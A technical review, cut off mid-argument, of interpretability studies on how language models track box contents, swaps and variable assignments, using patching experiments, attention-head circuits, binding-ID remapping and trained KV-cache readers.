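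Most of the circuit and erasure experiments include only prompts for which at least the first word of the model's answer was correct. This is sensible for explaining how a model succeeds, but it reveals little about why it fails. The repair test includes only prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so it can't show how many correct answers the same erasure would spoil.

Finally, every object's name is one of 100 common nouns, each a single token in the models' vocabularies. Prakash and colleagues used single-token objects for convenience, and a short, fixed list makes it practical to train a separate probe for each object. The models' answers may not depend much on this choice. Drożdż and Heilbron found that models tracked invented words and improbable objects about as well as ordinary ones. A T5 model that Kim and Schuster trained on rare names, such as "pomelo" and "furby", lost only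 a little accuracy when tested on common ones.

The tag's location could depend much more on the length of the object's name. "Fire extinguisher" has no single object token, so the tag might be on its last token or spread over several. A longer name could also make removal less global. In "Remove the red lamp from Box 0", the colour comes before "lamp", so a tag on "lamp" could apply to the red lamp but not to a blue one in another box.

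## Swapping the contents of two boxes

A swap sentence names two boxes but no object, so a model that lists every object mentioned together with the queried box will get the answer wrong. To answer correctly, a model has to combine the swap with a description of a different box.

Oh and Demberg studied how language models track swaps. In their example, a rabbit starts in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T. The operation is "Swap the items of Box S and Box R", and the prompt ends with the question "Which item does Box R contain?" followed by "Answer:". The correct answer is the sock. They tested four instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) and reported the most detailed results for Gemma-2-9B.

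### Global update or remapping

If the model updated globally, its activations at the end of the swap sentence would already pair R with the sock, S with the rabbit and T with the toy. Some psychologists think people follow stories in a similar way, by keeping a mental model of the situation up to date.

The alternative, which Oh and Demberg call "retrieval conditioned rebinding", leaves the descriptions' binding IDs as they are. The model applies the swap only to the ID it needs for the answer. If *i* and *j* are the IDs of the two swapped boxes, the remapping ρ turns the queried box's ID into the ID that the model looks up:

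$$\rho(i) = j, \qquad \rho(j) = i, \qquad \rho(k) = k \ \text{ for every other ID } k$$

In the example, the descriptions give R and the rabbit ID 0, S and the sock ID 1, and T and the toy ID 2:

| Queried box | Its ID | ID after remapping | Object with that ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | sock |
| S | 1 | 0 | rabbit |
| T | 2 | 2 | toy |

The answers are the same as after a global update, but the model needs only one row of the table. It can answer the question about R without computing that S now contains the rabbit.

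Oh and Demberg compare only these two accounts. They leave out rebinding at the operation, in which a model could write new associations for R and S while reading the swap, and nothing for T. So evidence against a global update doesn't by itself show that the model applies the swap only when it reaches the question.

### Where the model gets the sock

Oh and Demberg first traced how information about R, S and the sock reaches the answer in Gemma-2-9B. They ran a separate patching experiment for each, using pairs of texts that differ only in that item. For the sock, they patched from a text with a sock in Box S into one with a cup, and measured how often this restored the answer "sock" across 300 examples.

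Information about the object's name moves directly from the word "sock" in the description to the last token in later layers, without passing through the box labels or the swap sentence. Information about R and S takes a longer route. Their first mentions seem to matter little, and most of their effect appears from the swap sentence onwards, moving towards the end of the prompt.

This result is good evidence against a record that lists objects by name. If the model had copied "sock" to the tokens of the swap sentence, patching those tokens should have changed the answer. But the result is compatible with a record of IDs. While reading the swap, the model could store that R now goes with ID 1, and retrieve the word "sock" from its description only after the question. The object's name would take the same route in both cases.

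The weak effect of patching the first mentions of R and S is also hard to interpret. The sock occurs once in the prompt, but R occurs three times and S twice, so patching one mention of R or S leaves the others unchanged.

### The full stop and the colon

A second experiment tests more directly when the model resolves the swap. Oh and Demberg patched either the full stop at the end of the swap sentence or the colon after "Answer". They asked about R, S and T, because patching the full stop should carry over the contents of all three boxes if the model stores a complete record there. Patching the full stop affected only the answer about R. Patching the colon had a stronger and more consistent effect across the boxes.

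The strong effect at the colon would occur under either account, so even a model with a perfect running record would show it. Everything that determines the answer has to reach the last token, and in the final layers that token's residual stream contains the answer itself.

The result at the full stop is more informative. If the full stop held a complete record, the other boxes should have been affected too, and rebinding at the operation should have affected both R and S. However, the test covers only one token of the swap sentence, and a record could be on the box labels instead. In a similar task with program code, Wu and Shomali found that the information about where to read later was on the name of the variable that the operation reads. Patching "S" and "R" in the swap sentence and asking about all three boxes would better test rebinding at the operation.

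The local effect also shows that the model does some processing before the question. Oh and Demberg conclude that information about the swap is present at that point, but the model resolves the binding mainly at the answer. Both patching experiments gave consistent results with five boxes and an additional distractor swap.

### A circuit for one swap

Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible for this. They used path patching, with the score and pruning rule that Prakash and colleagues used for descriptions in Llama-7B. Five rounds on 100 prompts gave 145 candidate heads. They dropped those that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy, which left 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2-9B.

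| Group | Name in the paper | Proposed role | Heads in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | binding anchor | marks the identity of Box S at its description | 0 |
| D | swap position transmitter | carries this information through the swap | 1 |
| C | position updater | attends to the box whose binding now applies | 9 |
| B | dereferencer | brings that binding to the colon | 17 |
| A | answer retriever | attends to "sock" and raises its score | 11 |

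Groups A and B have much the same roles as in the circuit for descriptions. The main difference is how group D influences group C. In Llama-7B, group C reads group D's output, whereas in the swap circuit, group D's output changes group C's query vectors and therefore where group C attends. This could redirect the lookup from R to S.

To evaluate the circuit, the researchers fixed all heads outside it at their average output and ran the model on 300 new examples. The circuit chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. An answer counts as correct if the right object scores higher than the other candidate objects, so guessing among three would give 33%. The right object's average lead over the others was also much smaller in the circuit, at 2.76 logits compared with 8.87 in the full model.

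The early part of the circuit is uncertain. The circuit has five groups only because the search ran for a fixed five rounds. Pruning removed all of group E in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. Oh and Demberg suggest that other heads supply the missing information, or that it is already in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, the only head in group D is in layer 17. Three of the nine heads in group C can't receive its output because they are in earlier layers (0, 8 and 16).

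The search may also have missed heads that process the swap sentence. It compared each prompt with a corrupted version that had the same structure but put the objects in different boxes. If the labels and the swap sentence also stayed the same, a head that only encodes "R and S trade contents" would have the same output on both prompts, so patching it would have no effect. Changing which boxes the sentence swaps would help find such heads.

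### Sending the lookup to the rabbit

The proposed circuit resembles the lookback that Prakash and colleagues found when a model processes stories about characters' beliefs. In a lookback, a pointer at a late token matches an address at an earlier one. Oh and Demberg tested whether one of the groups of heads selects the address. They copied only the heads' attention patterns at the colon, which determine which tokens the heads read from but not the information at those tokens.

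The pointer test uses these two texts, both with a question about Box R:

| | Descriptions, in order | Swap sentence names | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | R rabbit, S sock, T toy | S, then R | sock, mentioned second |
| Second text | S egg, R tree, T toy | R, then S | egg, mentioned first |

If the heads in a group determine the address, copying their attention patterns from the second text should direct the model to the rabbit, the first object in the first text. "Rabbit" isn't the right answer to either text. Copying the patterns of group B raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79 on average over 300 pairs.

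In the control, the second text has new objects but the same boxes and swap. The address is the same in both texts, so copying the patterns should not redirect the lookup. The logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26. Oh and Demberg conclude that group B determines where the model reads and doesn't transfer the object itself.

The control adds little evidence, because it could hardly have failed. An attention pattern is a set of weights on the tokens of the receiving text, which doesn't contain the word "egg", and attention weights alone cannot introduce a word. It is therefore puzzling that patching group A raised the score of "egg" in other models. Testing whether group B passes on the object's name would require copying the heads' outputs, as in the earlier work on Llama-7B.

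The 6.79 is still good evidence that group B's attention affects which object the model names. It doesn't show which tokens matter, because the second text reverses both the descriptions and the order of the boxes in the swap sentence. Group B might attend to the descriptions or to the label of the box that R swaps with. In the original text, that label comes first in the swap sentence, but the copied pattern would point to the second label, which is R's. R originally held the rabbit, so both explanations predict the same result.

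### Changing the IDs in queries and keys

The next experiment tests how the heads in group B find the right place. If they match binding IDs, the query vector at the colon and the key vectors in S's description should both contain the sock's ID, and changing the ID in either should redirect attention.

Oh and Demberg adapted the averaging method of Feng and Steinhardt, who had estimated the difference between two IDs in the residual stream. Here, they estimated it separately in the query and key vectors of each head in group B. They averaged the vectors for each ID over 100 prompts with random labels and objects, then subtracted one average from the other:

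$$\Delta^{Q}(i \to j) = \mu^{Q}(j) - \mu^{Q}(i) \qquad\qquad \Delta^{K}(i \to j) = \mu^{K}(j) - \mu^{K}(i)$$

Here μ is the average vector for an ID. In the example, the correct ID is 1, for S and the sock, and the alternative is 0, for R and the rabbit. There are three interventions:

- **Shift the query vector.** The researchers add the difference from ID 1 to ID 0 at the colon. The query vector should now match the keys in R's description, so attention should move to R and the rabbit.
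- **Shift the key vectors.** They leave the query vector alone and exchange the IDs in the keys of the two descriptions. The rabbit now has ID 1, so attention should again move to the rabbit.
- **Shift both.** The query vector now matches ID 0, but ID 0 is now on the sock. Attention should stay on the sock.

The combined test uses the same reasoning as Feng and Steinhardt's double exchange. If the two changes merely disrupted the model, they would be unlikely to cancel each other out.

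To measure the effect on attention, let *M_k* be the total attention to the description tokens with ID *k*. Apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero, the measure is

$$\Delta R = \log\left(\frac{M_j}{M_i}\right)_{\text{patched}} - \log\left(\frac{M_j}{M_i}\right)_{\text{original}}$$

A positive value means that attention moved from the correct pair towards the alternative. The table also shows the change in the alternative object's logit relative to the correct object's, and how often the pair that received the most attention changed.

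| Intervention in Gemma-2-9B | ΔR | Change in logits | Share of prompts where the main pair changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Query vector | 2.66 | 4.25 | 47% |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 31% |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 42% |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 35% |
| Query vector and keys | −0.12 | 1.57 | 12% |

Shifting the query vector changed the ratio of attention by a factor of about 14 in favour of the alternative pair. Shifting the key vector had a similar effect, and shifting both left attention almost unchanged. This is what one would expect if the heads match IDs.

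The rows for boxes and objects show that the answer comes from the object's token. Changing only the box keys moved attention but not the logits, presumably because the box tokens don't contain the object's name. In these prompts, the box comes before the object, so the object's token can hold both the object's name and the ID of its box. Changing the key of the object's token therefore affects the answer directly.

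However, the effects are only partial. Attention shifted away from the correct pair in fewer than half of the prompts. The average change of 4.25 logits is less than half of the correct object's usual lead of 8.87, so in a typical prompt the intervention would weaken the right answer without replacing it. The three measures don't include how often the answer changes. In the combined test, the cancellation was clear for attention but incomplete for the answer, as the alternative object still gained 1.57 logits, about three times as much as with a random direction.

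### Weaker evidence in the other models

Oh and Demberg found circuits in all four models. They differ in size and in how well they reproduce the full model's accuracy:

| Model | Full model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
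| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

In the pointer test, group B had the expected role in every model except Llama-3.2-3B. The experiments on query and key vectors gave less consistent results.

In Gemma-3-12B, the effects have the expected signs but are tiny. Shifting the query vector changed attention by 0.26 and the logits by 0.41. The correct object normally leads by 17.83 logits, so this change makes almost no difference to the answer. The combined effect on attention was −0.04, but a value near zero is weak evidence of cancellation when the effect was so small to begin with. These results are compatible with ID matching, but they do little to show that the model relies on it.

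The Llama models do not show the cancellation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the query shift moved attention slightly the wrong way (−0.46), the key shift moved it as expected (1.32), and the two together moved it further (1.69). In Llama-3.1-8B, the combined effect was 0.98. Low accuracy doesn't explain the result in Llama-3.2-3B, since Oh and Demberg found nearly the same values using only prompts the model answered correctly.

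The combined result follows largely from the other two. Once the keys have exchanged IDs, a query shift that would have favoured the rabbit favours the sock instead. To a first approximation, this gives

$$\Delta R_{\text{both}} \approx \Delta R_{\text{keys}} - \Delta R_{\text{query}}$$

For Llama-3.2-3B, the formula predicts 1.78, close to the measured 1.69. For Gemma-2-9B, it predicts −0.58, compared with a measured −0.12. The effects cancel only when the query and key shifts are about equally strong, so they don't cancel in Llama mainly because the query shift fails.

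Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry binding information mainly in their keys. This can't be the full explanation, because a key receives attention only if it matches the query vector. The query vector may identify a box by its label, in which case averaging over random labels would then remove that signal. This would fit Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that such lexical signals matter more when the object comes last in its clause, as it does here. But a lexical signal would not explain why changing the IDs in the keys has such a strong effect.

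The heads could also be biased toward one position in the list, regardless of which box the question is about. Exchanging the keys would then move attention even if the heads don't match IDs. Separate results for prompts where the correct object came first and prompts where it came second would show whether this is the case.

Other evidence also suggests that Llama-3.1-8B waits until the question to apply a swap. Wu and Shomali tested it on short programs in which two variables exchange their values. They copied the attention keys and values of the swap line from one program into another with different numbers. The model answered with the result of swapping the second program's own numbers in 82% of cases, and with the first program's result in only 1.3%. The copied line evidently determined which operation the model applied, but the model took the numbers from the second program's original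 assignments. The experiment doesn't show whether the model remaps binding IDs to apply the swap.

### What "rebinding" means

In Oh and Demberg's account, the original links stay in place after the swap, and the model uses a different ID when it answers a question about R. In the terms used here, this is mostly query-time computation. The word "rebinding" suggests instead that the model processes the swap by replacing the link between R and the rabbit with a new link between R and the sock.

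The paper's wording makes this easy to miss, because the abstract describes the model as using an "updated binding" and other passages refer to a "locally updated" ID for Box R. Here "local" means that the change concerns only the queried box, not that the model has stored a new association on the tokens of the swap sentence. Wu and Shomali describe the same result more clearly as a remapping at readout.

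The formula doesn't specify when the model computes the new ID. The model could compute it while reading the swap and store it at R for later use, or compute it only after the question. Either way, R's ID changes from 0 to 1 and the descriptions stay the same. The patching experiments suggest that the model computes the ID after the question, mainly because patching at the full stop had a limited effect. Tang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for other operations, but neither study rules out partial results on the tokens of an operation.

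### A rule that works for one swap

A model could solve these prompts with a simpler rule than the remapping formula. If the swap sentence mentions the queried box, the model could find the other box in that sentence and name that box's original object. Otherwise, it could name the object in the queried box's description. With a single swap, this rule gives the same answers as the formula and could produce the same attention patterns. The rule can fail when a second swap affects one of the same boxes, because the queried box's contents may then come from a box that the latest swap doesn't mention. The distractor swap in the five-box experiment doesn't show that the model can combine two relevant swaps.

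Using few boxes also favours an explanation based on binding IDs. Order of mention becomes unreliable in the middle of a list, and a list of three boxes hardly has a middle. If a model looks up one of twenty boxes by its label, remapping the box's position may not be enough to redirect the lookup, but five boxes are too few to test this.

Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their prompts are highly controlled, with letters as box labels and single-token objects. They also note that their averaging method assumes models represent IDs roughly linearly, so it could underestimate the mechanism in some models. A useful next test would swap two boxes in the middle of a long list and patch their positions and labels separately.

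## What an operation leaves in the model's memory

Oh and Demberg found that after a swap, the object's name seems to pass straight from its description to the answer. The tokens of the swap sentence could still hold the objects' names, even if the model never reads them from there to answer. Wu and Shomali tested whether they do by keeping the model that reads the operation fixed and training only the part that answers the query.

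### A frozen writer and a trained reader

Suppose Box F has the needle and Box B has the comb. The next sentence is "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", and the prompt ends with "Box F contains:". The answer is the comb. The swap sentence names neither object, but its tokens can attend to the descriptions, so their keys and values may contain something about the needle and the comb. The experiment has four steps:

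1. The original model processes the descriptions and the swap sentence, and its keys and values go into the KV cache. Wu and Shomali call this model the writer and never change its weights.
2. The same network processes the query and the answer, but with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can train. In this role they call it the reader.
3. A mask sets the reader's attention scores for all descriptions to minus infinity. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so the reader can attend to the swap sentence and the general instructions but not to the sentences that name the objects.
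4. Training adjusts the adapter until the reader names the right object as often as possible.

Training the adapter can't add information to the cache, because the adapter is active only at the query and the answer. These come after the swap sentence, and earlier tokens never depend on later ones. The writer also recomputes the cache without the adapter at every training step. The adapter can learn which objects are common in such texts, but not that Box B has the comb in this one, so a reader that reliably answers "comb" must get that fact from the tokens of the swap sentence.

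As a control, Wu and Shomali trained other readers on the same texts, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but let them see the descriptions during training, as in ordinary fine-tuning. They then tested all readers with the descriptions hidden.

### Naming an object the reader cannot see

The table shows how often each reader named the object in the queried box. The ranges cover both swapped boxes and, for the trained readers, three training runs.

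| Model | Untrained reader | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained with descriptions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.78–1.00 |

The untrained readers succeeded every time when asked to name one of the swapped boxes instead of an object, so the mask isn't what makes them fail to name objects. They also respond slightly to what the swap tokens hold. In Llama-3.2-1B, copying in these tokens' keys and values from a text with different objects moved the scores towards those objects in all 32 test cases, but changed the answer in only one.

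The trained readers' success means that the swap tokens must contain something about the objects themselves. A marker for order of mention, such as "second object", wouldn't help a reader that has no access to the second description. A reader that recovered both objects but not which box each belonged to would be right half the time, and the trained readers did much better than that.

However, this doesn't show that the writer has carried out the swap. The token "F" might still be associated with the needle and "B" with the comb, and the reader might have learned to look at the other box's token. The results therefore fit both rebinding at the operation and a record of what each box held before the swap.

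The same method worked for moves in short stories from ToMi, a dataset about people's beliefs. Each story contains a sentence such as "Jack moved the apple to the green_box", and the question is where the apple was originally. Trained readers without access to the earlier sentences gave the original location at least 97% of the time, compared with 4% for the untrained reader. A move sentence can evidently leave a trace of a location it doesn't mention. By contrast, the probes that Tang and colleagues trained on moved objects gave no sign of the object's current location.

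### The variables in the operation and the others

A swap changes both of the boxes it mentions, so Wu and Shomali used short programs to separate what an operation changes from what it only reads. In each program, four variables have numbers from 10 to 25, and one line then changes something. For example, `a = b` changes `a` and only reads `b`.

Llama-3.1-8B readers trained to answer questions about all four variables, with the assignments hidden, learned to recover `a` and `b` but did little better than guessing on the two variables that the line doesn't mention. The result was the same for `a = b + 1`. In the tables below, the training loss is the average negative log-probability of the right number. Guessing among 16 numbers gives a loss of ln 16, or about 2.77.

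| Variable in `a = b + 1` | Loss at the start of training | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| `a`, which the line changes | 2.43 | 1.34 |
| `b`, which the line reads | 2.37 | 0.99 |
| the two others | 2.96 and 3.17 | 2.80 and 2.81 |

We would expect this if the model stores only what concerns the operation, and it is evidence against a running record on the tokens of that line. For `a = b + 1`, Wu and Shomali had planned to use a different measure, which required the answers about several variables to change together. It showed no effect because one of those variables had nothing to do with the operation. They chose to compare mentioned and unmentioned variables only afterwards, so the comparison is less of a prediction than it may seem, though the losses are hard to explain otherwise.

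A later token could still hold a record of all variables. When Wu and Shomali added a comment line after the swap and gave the readers only that line, accuracy fell to about 6%. But they had trained the readers on the swap line, so a reader trained on the comment line might do better.

### Copying a line from one program to another

The experiments so far show what a trained reader can recover, while the copying test from the section on swaps shows what the original model uses. In that test, all the assignments are visible, and the keys and values at the operation line of one program (the recipient) are replaced with those from another (the donor).

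Suppose the recipient has `a = 14`, `b = 18`, `c = 20` and `d = 11`, followed by the swap `a, b = b, a`, which makes `a` 18. In the donor, `b` is 20 and `c` is 18, so `a` ends up as 20. If the model applies the copied swap to the recipient's assignments, it should answer 18. If it reads a stored result, it should answer 20.

The original Llama-3.1-8B usually gave the recipient's answer and almost never the donor's stored result. The trained readers gave the donor's result 44% to 48% of the time, but these rates overstate how well the readers read it from the copied line, because the number also appears elsewhere in the recipient. In a smaller test with numbers that the recipient didn't contain, one trained reader gave the donor's result only 11% of the time for `a` and 20% for `b`.

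The swap line is identical in both programs, so this test can't show whether the line helps the model find the right number. The next two tests use `a = b + 1` to distinguish whether the line directs the model to where it should read, which Wu and Shomali call routing, or supplies the number itself, the payload.

| | Routing | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | `a = 14`, `b = 18`, `c = 20`, `d = 11`, then `a = b + 1` | `a = 14`, `b = 18`, `c = 22`, `d = 11`, then `a = b + 1` |
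| Change in the donor | the last line is `a = c + 1` | `b = 22` |
| Recipient's own answer | 19 | 19 |
| Answer if the copied line has the effect | 21 | 23 |

In the routing test, both programs have the same numbers. The original model answered 21 in 64% of cases after the copy, and in less than 1% without it. When Wu and Shomali also hid the line `c = 20`, the model never answered 21. So the copied line makes the model read the value of `c`, which is 20, and add one. Mistral-7B did the same, and training the readers did not remove this behaviour.

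Unsurprisingly, a line containing "c" directs the model to `c`. A further experiment on the original model separated the variable's name from its other properties. The copied line redirected the answer 41% of the time when only the name differed, 32% when only the position of the assignment differed, and 13% when only the number differed. These results resemble the mix of lexical and positional signals that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found for descriptions. They conflict with the main text of Wu and Shomali's paper, where they describe the original model as routing "by value". That description fits the trained readers better.

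In the payload test, all four assignments were hidden. The reader saw only `a = b + 1`, and could get 23 only by using the 22 in the copied line. Trained readers answered 23 in 47% to 51% of cases, and the original model did in 12%. With an unrelated donor, no reader answered 23 in more than 5% of cases.

When the assignments were visible, the trained readers still answered 23 in 30% to 51% of cases, but mostly by a different method. Hiding `c = 22` lowered this rate by 22 to 38 percentage points, so they seem to have used the stored 22 to find a visible line with the same number. The original model almost never did this. It didn't use the stored number even when it had no other source. In one test, hiding only the line that assigns `b` lowered its accuracy from 93% to zero.

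### The token that names the variable

Llama-3.1-8B stores the 22 at the "b" in `a = b + 1`. Copying only this token's keys and values had the same effect as copying those of the whole line, while copying those of the other tokens had no effect. Most of the effect came from layers 12 to 15 of the model's 32, and a smaller part came from layers 8 to 11. In Mistral-7B, the layers corresponding to 12 to 15 are 14 to 17.

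Wu and Shomali also replaced the token's state with its state from a program whose last line reads a variable with no value. This removed most of the trained readers' ability to recover the number. Overwriting the "a" in the same line had no effect.

The original model uses the same token for routing. With all assignments visible, overwriting that token at layers 12 to 15 lowered the model's accuracy from 99% to 24%. In about half the cases, the model then added one to the old value of `a`, as if the line were `a = a + 1`.

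So the token "b" holds the 22 that the operation reads, not the 23 it produces. When Wu and Shomali asked a trained reader for `b` after the copy, it often answered 22, and when they asked for `a`, it added one. The vectors at "b" can't contain the result, because the model hasn't reached "+ 1" yet. Copying the "+" or the "1", where the result could have been stored, had no effect. Even the trained readers therefore do part of the computation at the query.

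The location may explain why earlier probes found so little. Tang and colleagues probed the box tokens only at the last layer, whereas Wu and Shomali found the information in the keys and values of the middle layers. But the studies also differ in other ways, since Tang and colleagues used linear probes, different models and operations that name their objects. The obvious next step would be to probe the box tokens in the middle layers. In an instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, one of the models that Tang and colleagues studied, overwriting the variable's token at layers 12 to 15 lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. The model evidently uses the token at those layers, but Wu and Shomali trained no reader for this model because it solved too few of the programs.

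### Looking up a value or computing it

A trained reader might recover the comb from the swap tokens because they store it in much the same form as in its description. It might instead reconstruct the comb from scattered information that no part of the original model could use. The information comes from the cache in both cases, but only the first would justify calling it a stored record of the box's contents.

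Wu and Shomali tried to narrow this down by training only half of the adapter at a time. The query-key half determines where the reader attends, and the value-output half determines what it does with the information. On the code swap, the full adapter reached 71% and 82% accuracy for the two variables. The query-key half alone reached 71% and 80%, and the value-output half alone reached 70% and 34%. Redirecting attention is therefore enough, which is some evidence for a lookup. But new attention patterns can also combine information in new ways, and Wu and Shomali did not compare adapters of other sizes, so the question remains open.

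The readers' failures suggest that they didn't learn a general lookup. Readers trained on numbers from 10 to 25 were right only 3% to 17% of the time on numbers from 30 to 45. They failed because the answer was outside the trained range. When only the answer was outside it, two of three readers fell below 5% accuracy, but when only the other numbers in the program were outside it, accuracy stayed above 70%. Readers trained on numbers from 10 to 99 were right 36% to 47% of the time on numbers from 30 to 45, but still failed on numbers from 200 to 299.

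Training a different reader recovered some of the numbers from 30 to 45, so the cache must already have contained usable information about them. A reader's failure, like a probe's, is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. A reader trained on three box operations also answered "nothing" in all 256 tests of a fourth, but this probably reflects the reader's limits more than a lack of information in the cache.

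Training also made the readers worse at the ordinary task with all assignments visible, by 2 to 17 percentage points on the code swap. The trained readers are useful for finding out what the cache contains, but they are not improved models.

### Untrained models that do use later tokens

Some experiments suggest that ordinary models rely more on information that earlier text leaves at later tokens than the boxes results imply. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models instructions for customer support. One line contained the customer's account status, and a later rule specified which requests to refuse for each status. Li then changed the keys and values of the status but not those of any later tokens. Llama-3.1-8B still made the decision that fitted the old status. Recomputing the later tokens changed the decision completely, and replacing only the eight most influential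 ones produced about three quarters of the change.

Li concludes that models store decisions, such as "refuse this refund", while reading the prompt. This makes more sense for a rule than for a box, because a rule makes it useful to work out the decision before the request arrives. But some of the influential tokens belonged to the final instruction, which comes after the request, so part of what Li found may be computation at query time. The effect was also weaker for simple lookups, where the original field accounted for 25% to 63% of the answer. A question about a box is closer to a lookup than to a policy decision.

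Later tokens can also help a model find an answer without containing it. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a person's name from a short prompt. When they stopped the last token from attending to the name, the model nearly always failed, so the surrounding words rarely supplied the name. But the model also did worse when the last token could attend to the name and the surrounding words could not. In two of the five prompts, it often gave a wrong name or none, because the last token attended less to the correct name. Restoring that attention fixed almost all of these errors. This result agrees with the finding that the original model uses an operation mainly to determine where to read. The experiment doesn't show whether a trained reader could have recovered the name from the surrounding words.

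Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, found a similar effect in longer chains of facts. One text says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. The question is who employed the original creator. When the original sentence about the creator was hidden, three models answered such questions correctly 74% to 82% of the time. When the researchers also recomputed the later tokens without access to that sentence, accuracy fell to between 33% and 60%, although no token had changed position. The later tokens must have kept some information about the hidden fact that the models could use without further training. In 520 of the 600 cases the answer itself still appeared in the text, so this information may often have just helped the models choose among visible names.

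### A stricter test of a state change

Finding an object's name on an operation's tokens doesn't show that the model treats it as the current contents of a box. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, propose a stricter test. An edit to the activations counts as a change of state only if the model applies the next operation to the edited value. If *s* is the original state, *s̃* the edited one and *m* the next operation, the model should continue with

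$$m(\tilde{s}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad m(s)$$

For example, suppose an edit changes the contents of Box 1 from the key to the coin, and the text then swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. If the edit changed the state, the model should now place the coin in Box 2. If the text instead moves the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, the model should place the coin in Box 3. An edit that only made the word "coin" more likely would not cause the model to update the coin's location after each operation.

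Shih and colleagues applied the test to an abstract puzzle with eight states, in which part of the state depends on the order of the moves. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the state after every move. Then they edited the activations at the latest written state but left the text unchanged. The model continued from the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly.

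They also copied in activations from another text where a different move came next, so that repeating that text's next state would give the wrong answer. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, so it was computing from the edited state rather than copying an answer that came with it.

The original model and a version trained only on final answers both failed the test, even though a probe could read the relevant part of the state perfectly in both. That part was easy to read because it was a written token. The failure doesn't rule out states of this kind elsewhere in ordinary models.

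Wu and Shomali's trained readers come close to passing when they add one to a copied 22. The original model rarely does this, and in their experiments the addition is part of the copied line, not a later operation. A full test would need a second line, such as `c = a + 1` after `a = b + 1`, so that changing the stored value of `b` on the first line should also change `c`. Each of their texts contains only one update, so it is unknown whether the second line would hold the result of the first or the model would have to go back to `b`.

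## Operations whose result depends on earlier operations

An operation may be unrelated to the ones before it. After "Put the ring into Box 1", a model can process "Remove the lamp from Box 2" as if the ring didn't exist. Order begins to matter when an operation changes a box's contents without naming the objects involved. "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" names the object, but "Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1" names only the boxes, as a swap does, so its effect depends on all earlier operations on Box 0.

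### When the last mention is enough

If every object is unique, every operation is possible when it occurs, and every operation names its object, then the last sentence that mentions an object determines where it is, since any later change would have to mention the object again. After a description or a put operation, the object is in the box named in that sentence. After a move it is at the destination, and after a removal it is in no box.

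For example, the apple might move from Box 0 to Box 1, then to Box 2, then to Box 5. The last move is enough to place it in Box 5, so the model can ignore the earlier ones. It has to find the last mention of each object, but it can do this for all objects at once, so the number of successive steps doesn't grow with the number of moves.

Because this argument comes from the rules of the task rather than from an experiment, it shows that a model could answer this way but not that any model does. CodeLlama, for example, often leaves out an object that was removed and then put into another box. Still, the argument supports Tang and colleagues' suspicion that models have little need to apply operations in order when the operations name their objects.

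### Two swaps that share a box

The shortcut fails with two swaps. Box R has a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text describes swapping the contents of R and S, then those of S and T.

| After | Box R | Box S | Box T |
|---|---|---|---|
| the descriptions | rabbit | sock | toy |
| the swap of R and S | sock | rabbit | toy |
| the swap of S and T | sock | toy | rabbit |

The rabbit is mentioned only in the description of Box R, but it ends up in Box T. To answer correctly when asked about T, a model has to trace T back to S and S back to R. If it stopped at S and used that box's original description, it would answer "sock", which is wrong because the first swap had already put the rabbit in S.

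In terms of binding IDs, R, S and T have the IDs 0, 1 and 2. The first swap gives a remapping ρ₁ that exchanges 0 and 1, and the second gives ρ₂, which exchanges 1 and 2. To find what is in T, the model has to apply the later swap first:

$$\rho_1(\rho_2(2)) = \rho_1(1) = 0 \;\text{(rabbit)} \qquad\qquad \rho_2(\rho_1(2)) = \rho_2(2) = 1 \;\text{(sock)}$$

Applying the swaps in the order of the text therefore also leads to the sock. The two mistakes give different answers for the other boxes:

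| Queried box | Correct | Latest swap of the box, read against the descriptions | Swaps applied in text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | sock | sock | toy |
| S | toy | toy | rabbit |
| T | rabbit | sock | sock |

A model that works out each swap using only the initial descriptions, ignoring the other swap, would still be right about two of the three boxes. A good average score on two-swap texts is therefore weak evidence that a model combines the swaps. Oh and Demberg leave such cases to future work.

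### Combining operations in pairs

A model that traces a chain one step per layer needs 100 layers for 100 swaps, more than most models have. A faster method combines the operations before applying them to any objects. The two swaps above combine into a single rule in which R gets what S had, S gets what T had, and T gets what R had. The model can compute this rule without any information about the rabbit.

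With eight swaps, it could combine neighbours into four rules, those into two, and those into one. Each round halves the number of rules, so *n* operations take about log₂ *n* rounds, and 100 operations take seven. This works because the grouping makes no difference as long as the order stays the same:

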